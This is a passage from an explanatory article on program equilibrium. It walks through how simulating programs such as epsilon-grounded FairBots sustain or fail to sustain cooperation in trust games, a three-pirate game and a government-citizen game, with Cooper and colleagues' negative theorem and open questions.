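The new bots also have an advantage over the original ones in two-player games. In the other trust game, for example, player 2 has to return either 2 or 4 of the 6 dollars it receives. Unlike the original bots, the new ones can sustain an agreement that player 1 always sends and player 2 returns each amount about half the time.

With a history that includes the time steps, it becomes possible to distinguish a permitted 2 from a forbidden one. Cooper and colleagues use the following policies:

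- Player 2 returns 4 on odd time steps and 2 on even ones.
- Player 1 keeps its money if the latest action in its history is a return of 2 on an odd time step. Otherwise it sends.

If both players submit these bots, player 1 always sends. At ε = 0.1, player 2's real program is on an odd time step with probability 10/19, so player 1 gets about 3.05 and player 2 about 2.95.

Player 2 can gain only by returning 2 on odd time steps. Let x be the overall probability that its real program is on an odd time step and returns 2. Player 1's bot catches this with probability (1 − ε)x, so at ε = 0.1 player 2 expects

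(1 − 0.9x)(2.95 + 2x).

For small x, player 2 gains 2x when player 1 still sends, but loses about 2.65x because player 1 sometimes keeps the money. The net loss is greater for larger x. If player 2 always returns 2, x is 10/19, and player 2 gets about 2.11. By the same calculation for general ε, player 2 has no profitable deviation if ε is at most 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

Player 1 could punish more harshly by keeping its money whenever its history contains a forbidden 2. A player 2 who always returned 2 would then get only 0.4 at ε = 0.1, because player 1 would send only on time step 1. The loss that Cooper and colleagues calculate for a deviating player 2 corresponds to this harsher policy. For a program that always returns 2 with probability q and follows the agreement otherwise, the loss tends to q(2 + q) as ε tends to zero.

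Player 1 also can't deviate by sending only when player 2 will return 4, because player 2's program decides this by its time step, which depends on random numbers that player 1's program doesn't have. Player 1 can only choose between keeping 3 for certain and getting 3.05 on average by sending, so it sends. If the programs shared a random sequence, player 1's program could detect when player 2's was on an even time step and gain 1 by keeping the money on those steps. Player 2's bot would then need its own punishment to prevent this.

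## What no simulating program can achieve without shared randomness

Without a shared random sequence, the ε-grounded bots can't keep the three pirates cooperating or sustain the fair outcome in the trust game where player 2 could keep all 6 dollars. Even without shared randomness, other simulating programs can sustain the fair outcome in the trust game, but Cooper and colleagues prove that none can keep the pirates cooperating.

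### Programs that only run each other

Cooper and colleagues call a program *simulationist* if it uses its opponents' code only by running it, and only on certain inputs. Running a program requires supplying opponents for it, and these must be either programs that the players submitted or other simulationist programs. A simulationist program may supply any random numbers.

The definition is recursive but not circular, because some programs run nothing at all. DefectBot is simulationist for that reason. A program that runs its opponent against DefectBot is therefore also simulationist, as is one that runs its opponent against *that* program. The ε-grounded bots qualify too. CliqueBot and the proof-based FairBot don't, because they work on the opponent's text.

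Without the restriction, a program could get information about its opponent's text indirectly. Suppose player 1 writes a program called Checker, which cooperates if its opponent's code has an even number of characters and otherwise defects. Player 1's submitted program then runs player 2's program with Checker as the opponent. If player 2 submitted an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, that FairBot cooperates outright 10% of the time and otherwise runs Checker on its own code and copies the result. So it always cooperates if its code has an even number of characters, and defects 90% of the time if the number is odd. Player 1's program can therefore respond to the text without reading it. Checker could also compare the code with a stored copy, and then an extra space would matter again, as it does for CliqueBot.

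One could object that two FairBots that differ by a space really do behave differently against Checker, so player 1's program is still responding only to behaviour. With three players, this defence fails as well:

1. Player 1's program runs player 2's program and gives it two opponents, a Checker that compares texts and player 3's program.
2. Player 2's program runs its first opponent, Checker, on two inputs. One is player 3's program and the other is a program that player 2 has stored.
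3. Checker cooperates if the two texts match and otherwise defects. Player 2's program outputs the same action, which player 1's program receives.

Player 1's program can now treat player 3's program differently from another program that gives the same output on every input. Oesterheld told AXRP that without a restriction on the inputs, one can "smuggle" text comparison back in. The recursive definition rules out both examples because Checker isn't simulationist.

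### Simulating twice

In the fair outcome of the trust game, player 1 sends its 3 dollars and player 2 returns 4 of the resulting 6, for payoffs of 4 and 2. The players can sustain this by submitting two quite different programs:

```
Player 1: run player 2's program twice, on separate random numbers
          if both runs return 4: send
          otherwise: keep
Player 2: return 4
```

Player 1's program can give its two runs separate random numbers by using the odd entries of its sequence for one and the even entries for the other. Neither program needs an ε, since player 2's program doesn't run any other program.

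Suppose player 2 switches to a program that is greedy with probability q. The real run and the two simulated runs use independent random numbers, so player 1's program sends with probability (1 − q)². When it does, player 2 gets 6 if it is greedy and 2 if it is fair, or 2 + 4q on average. Its expected payoff is therefore

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q).

The slope of this expression is −12q(1 − q), which is negative for every q between 0 and 1. Player 2 does best at q = 0, where it gets 2. With only one simulation, its payoff would be (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which rises at first:

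| Player 2 is greedy with probability | Its payoff with one simulation | Its payoff with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 1.94 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 gets 4, the most it can get in this game, so it has no reason to switch either. Using one random number for every time step defeats the ε-grounded bots, but it doesn't help player 2 here because the two simulated runs share no random numbers.

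This solution works because only player 2 is tempted to deviate. Oesterheld said on AXRP that if only one player has to simulate, its program can run 10,000 simulations. In a prisoner's dilemma, player 2 can't submit CooperateBot, because player 1 would then defect. So both programs have to simulate, and if both simulate twice most of the time, the simulations may never end.

A lopsided arrangement can still work. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which player 1's payoffs are 7, 3, 1 and 0 and player 2's are the standard 4, 3, 1 and 0. With payoffs like player 1's, a single simulation doesn't deter occasional defection. But suppose the players submit these programs:

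- Player 1's program cooperates outright with probability 0.5. Otherwise it runs player 2's program once and copies its action.
- Player 2's program cooperates outright with probability 0.2. Otherwise it runs player 1's program twice, on separate random numbers, and cooperates only if both runs do.

Player 1's program starts 0.5 simulations on average and player 2's starts 1.6. The runs alternate between the two programs, so every two levels multiply the expected number of runs by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. The simulations therefore end with probability 1. Since every run at the bottom cooperates, both real programs cooperate.

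If player 1 switches to a program that rarely defects, player 2's program defects about 1.6 times as often as player 1 does. Player 1 then gains 4 from each of its defections but loses about 4.8. If player 1 always defects, it gets 2.2 instead of 3, and defecting with any probability in between doesn't help it either. Player 2 gains 1 from each of its defections but loses 1.5, because player 1's program copies half of them. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, although no pair of ε-grounded bots with private randomness can sustain cooperation with certainty in this game.

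Programs can improve on the ε-grounded bots by taking several independent samples of what an opponent does, or by simulating to different depths from one another. The proof about the pirates has to cover every program that uses either method.

### Deviating only on late time steps

Every simulationist program has a time step, which is counted from the levels of simulation beneath it, just as for the ε-grounded bots. In the trust game above, player 2's program is always on time step 1 and player 1's is always on time step 2. In general, the time step depends on the program's random numbers.

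A player can use this count to hide a deviation. Suppose player 1 replaces its agreed program with one that works as follows:

1. It runs the agreed program against the other players' agreed programs and counts how many levels of simulation this takes.
2. If the agreed program is on a time step before 4, the new program outputs the same action as the agreed one.
3. If it is on time step 4 or later, the new program plays something else.

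(If another program runs it against different opponents, it simply does what the agreed program would do.)

Player 2's program on time step 4 has three levels of simulation beneath it, so any run of player 1's program that it starts, directly or indirectly, is on time step 3 or earlier. On those time steps, the new program acts the same as the agreed one. Player 2's program can't tell the two programs apart by their text either, because all the programs in the tree are simulationist. It therefore outputs what it would have output if nobody had deviated. Only a program on time step 5 or later can detect the deviation.

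The negative result of Cooper and colleagues turns this into a test for any equilibrium of simulationist programs. For every player i and every time step t₀, player i must have nothing to gain by deviating from t₀ onwards, even though each other player can respond only if its own program is on a time step after t₀. If the agreed actions c are the same on all time steps, one can write the test as

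v_i ≥ min over s_j of u_i( (1 − p)c_i + p d_i ; (1 − q_j)c_j + q_j s_j for each j ≠ i ).

Here v_i is player i's agreed payoff and d_i is what it plays when it deviates. Player i deviates with probability p, the chance that its program is on time step t₀ or later. Player j punishes by playing s_j, and q_j is the chance that its program is past time step t₀. The programs share no random numbers, so these events are independent.

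Unlike with the ε-grounded bots, a punisher may be more likely to detect a deviation than the deviator is to deviate, because the players can choose how their time steps are distributed. But if a program halts with probability 1, the probability that it is beyond time step t₀ must tend to zero as t₀ grows.

The test gives the punishers more help than they would have in practice. They can choose their punishments for this particular t₀ and d_i, and they learn the deviator's exact probabilities on each earlier time step, whereas a real program would get only samples. Simulationist programs therefore can't sustain agreed payoffs that fail the test, however many samples they take, and they may still be unable to sustain payoffs that pass.

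### Threats to run forever

The theorem needs one more condition, because the definition of equilibrium compares a player's program only with alternatives that halt against the other players' programs. Suppose pirate 2's program simulates pirate 1's and loops forever if it finds a defection. A version of pirate 1's program that sometimes defects would then fail to halt against it, so the definition would ignore that deviation. Such threats could make almost anything count as an equilibrium, including payoffs below a player's minimax value.

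Cooper and colleagues therefore require programs to halt *output independently*. The programs must halt with probability 1, and must still do so if one player switches to any other program that halts on every input on which the old one halted, whatever the new program outputs. A player can then always switch to playing its minimax strategy directly, so no equilibrium gives it less than its minimax value. The ε-grounded bots meet this condition because their random numbers determine when they stop, whatever actions the simulations return.

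### Why the pirates can't cooperate

The pirates get 10 pieces each if all three cooperate. Every other combination of actions gives them at most 29 pieces in total, so they can get 10 each only if everyone always cooperates. Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can sustain this cooperation.

Suppose some simulationist programs could too. Pirate 1 considers defecting from some time step onwards, which its program reaches with probability p, where p is at least 3/4. The others can't deter this by defecting in return, because pirate 1 gets 14 pieces whenever it defects, or at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5 on average. They have to hire lawyers, and both have to do it at once. (As before, mixing the two punishments doesn't help.)

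To give the punishers the best possible chance, assume that pirate 3 always hires a lawyer. Pirate 2 does so with probability r, the chance that its program is on a later time step than the one where pirate 1 starts to defect. If both hire lawyers, pirate 1 gets 9 and so loses 1. Otherwise it gains 4 whenever it defects. Its expected gain is

4p(1 − r) − r,

which is zero or negative only if r ≥ 4p/(4p + 1). At p = 3/4, this bound is 3/4, and it rises with p. So pirate 2's program must also reach the later time step with probability at least 3/4.

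But pirate 2 can now deviate from *that* time step onwards, and the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. (Pirate 2 also gets 14 if all three defect.) Pirate 1's program must then be on an even later time step with probability at least 3/4, and so on. Starting from the first time step, which every program reaches, the requirements are:

| Who deviates, and from which time step | Least probability of doing so | Who has to detect it | Least probability of being on a later time step |
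|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1, from 1 | 1 | Pirate 2 | 0.8 |
| Pirate 2, from 2 | 0.8 | Pirate 1 | 0.762 |
| Pirate 1, from 3 | 0.762 | Pirate 2 | 0.753 |
| Pirate 2, from 4 | 0.753 | Pirate 1 | 0.751 |

The last column approaches 3/4 but never drops below it. Both programs would need at least a 75% chance of being beyond any given time step, however late. That's impossible for programs that halt. Without shared randomness, simulationist programs therefore can't give the pirates 10 pieces each, and Tennenholtz's folk theorem doesn't hold for these programs.

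The same argument rules out cooperation with certainty in the prisoner's dilemma where both players have payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0. If player 1 defects with probability p and player 2 responds by defecting with probability q, player 1 gains 4p − 3q − 3pq. Deterring this requires q ≥ 4p/(3 + 3p). Starting from p = 1, successive responses must have defection probabilities of at least 0.67, 0.53, 0.46 and so on, which approach 1/3 and never fall below it. The lopsided arrangement worked because only player 1 had much to gain from defecting, so player 2's program could simulate more than player 1's.

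### A government and 99 citizens

The ε-grounded bots all have geometrically distributed time steps, in which each time step is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. To show that this is not always the best choice, Cooper and colleagues use a game with 100 players. A government chooses between democracy and dictatorship, and 99 citizens each pay or evade taxes. The government's payoffs are:

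| | All citizens pay | Between 1 and 98 evade | All 99 evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| **Dictatorship** | 1 | 1 | −100 |

In a democracy, a citizen gets 0 for paying and 1 for evading. In a dictatorship, a citizen gets −0.1 for paying and −10 for evading. Cooper and colleagues define the last payoff as −10 but calculate with −100; the conclusions hold for both values. Can the players sustain a democracy in which everyone pays?

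If a citizen evades with probability p, and the government detects it and responds with dictatorship with probability q, the citizen expects to gain

p − 0.1q − 10.9pq.

When p is tiny, the last term is negligible. The dictatorship then occurs mostly in games where the citizen has paid, and there it lowers the citizen's payoff by only 0.1. So q must be about ten times as large as p, and the government must be far more likely than any citizen to be on very late time steps. With geometric time steps, the government's program must therefore have a smaller ε than any citizen's.

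But the citizens also have to deter the government, which suffers in a dictatorship only if all 99 of them evade at once. Suppose the government turns to dictatorship from the latest time step that its program reaches with at least 93% probability. If its ε is smaller than the citizens', each citizen is on a later time step with less than 93% probability, so all 99 detect the change in fewer than one game in a thousand. The government gains 0.93 from dictatorship. It loses at most 0.7 from tax evasion in the games where it is still democratic, and less than 0.08 from being overthrown. Its net gain is at least 0.15, so geometric time steps can't deter it.

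Cooper and colleagues propose these instead:

| Time step | Government | Each citizen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99% |
| 3 or later | 19.8% | 1% |

Beyond the time steps in the table, the probabilities fall by 1% with each step. If the government is always a dictatorship, every citizen detects it and evades taxes. If it deviates only from time step 2, it does so in 20% of games. Each citizen then has a 1% chance of detecting it, but in 63% of games at least one of the 99 citizens does and evades taxes. The government is usually still democratic in those games and loses 10, so deviating loses it about 4.8 on average.

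A citizen who always evades faces a dictatorship in about 20% of games and loses about 1.2 on average. A citizen who starts evading only at time step 3 evades in 1% of games and gains at most 0.01. The government reaches a later time step almost 20 times as often, so the citizen loses about 0.02 just from paying taxes under a dictatorship.

No player can profit from a late deviation, so the theorem doesn't rule out the democracy. This doesn't show that programs can sustain it, and Cooper and colleagues don't construct any that do.

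### Open questions

In two-player games, the theorem leaves many outcomes open. Cooper and colleagues show that agreed strategies pass its test if they meet three conditions. Both players must get strictly more than their minimax values. Any other pair of strategies must leave at least one player worse off. If both players deviate so rarely that their deviations almost never coincide, the combined effect must hurt at least one of them. The proof gives player 1 geometric time steps and places player 2 on late time steps just often enough to deter player 1. It then shows that player 1 is also late often enough to deter player 2.

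It is still unknown whether simulationist programs can sustain every outcome of this kind. Cooper and colleagues sketch a general program that might. Each player's program draws its time step from a distribution chosen for that player, then simulates the others only on earlier time steps, which limits the depth of the simulations. It sets a simulated program's time step by replacing the first random number in that program's sequence. It takes many independent samples on the early time steps and one on each of the later ones.

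The program also must not punish a player for punishing somebody else, so it reruns the simulations that each player's agreed program would have made and checks whether the simulated action is the correct response to them. The hope is that deviations on late time steps are so rare that the harshest available punishment will deter them, even with one sample each.

The paper's Conjecture 1 concerns a game that matches this program. Each player learns its own time step and gets the same limited number of samples from earlier ones, along with what the sampled players would have observed. The paper states only the conjecture's premise, that some payoffs are an equilibrium of this game. The missing conclusion is presumably that simulationist programs can achieve those payoffs too. Even a proof would leave a gap between the conjecture and the negative theorem, which lets players learn exact probabilities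 instead of only samples. Nobody knows how many outcomes fall in that gap.

In February 2026, Oesterheld told AXRP that nobody had yet fully characterised what simulationist programs can achieve without shared randomness. He is fairly sure that proof-based programs can achieve the full folk theorem if they have a shared random sequence, perhaps by combining proofs with ε-grounding, but no paper has proved this. Duclaux and colleagues have since studied which proof-based programs support cooperation between two players. In their prisoner's dilemma with a fixed library of eight programs, the proof-based FairBot is the only one that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium.
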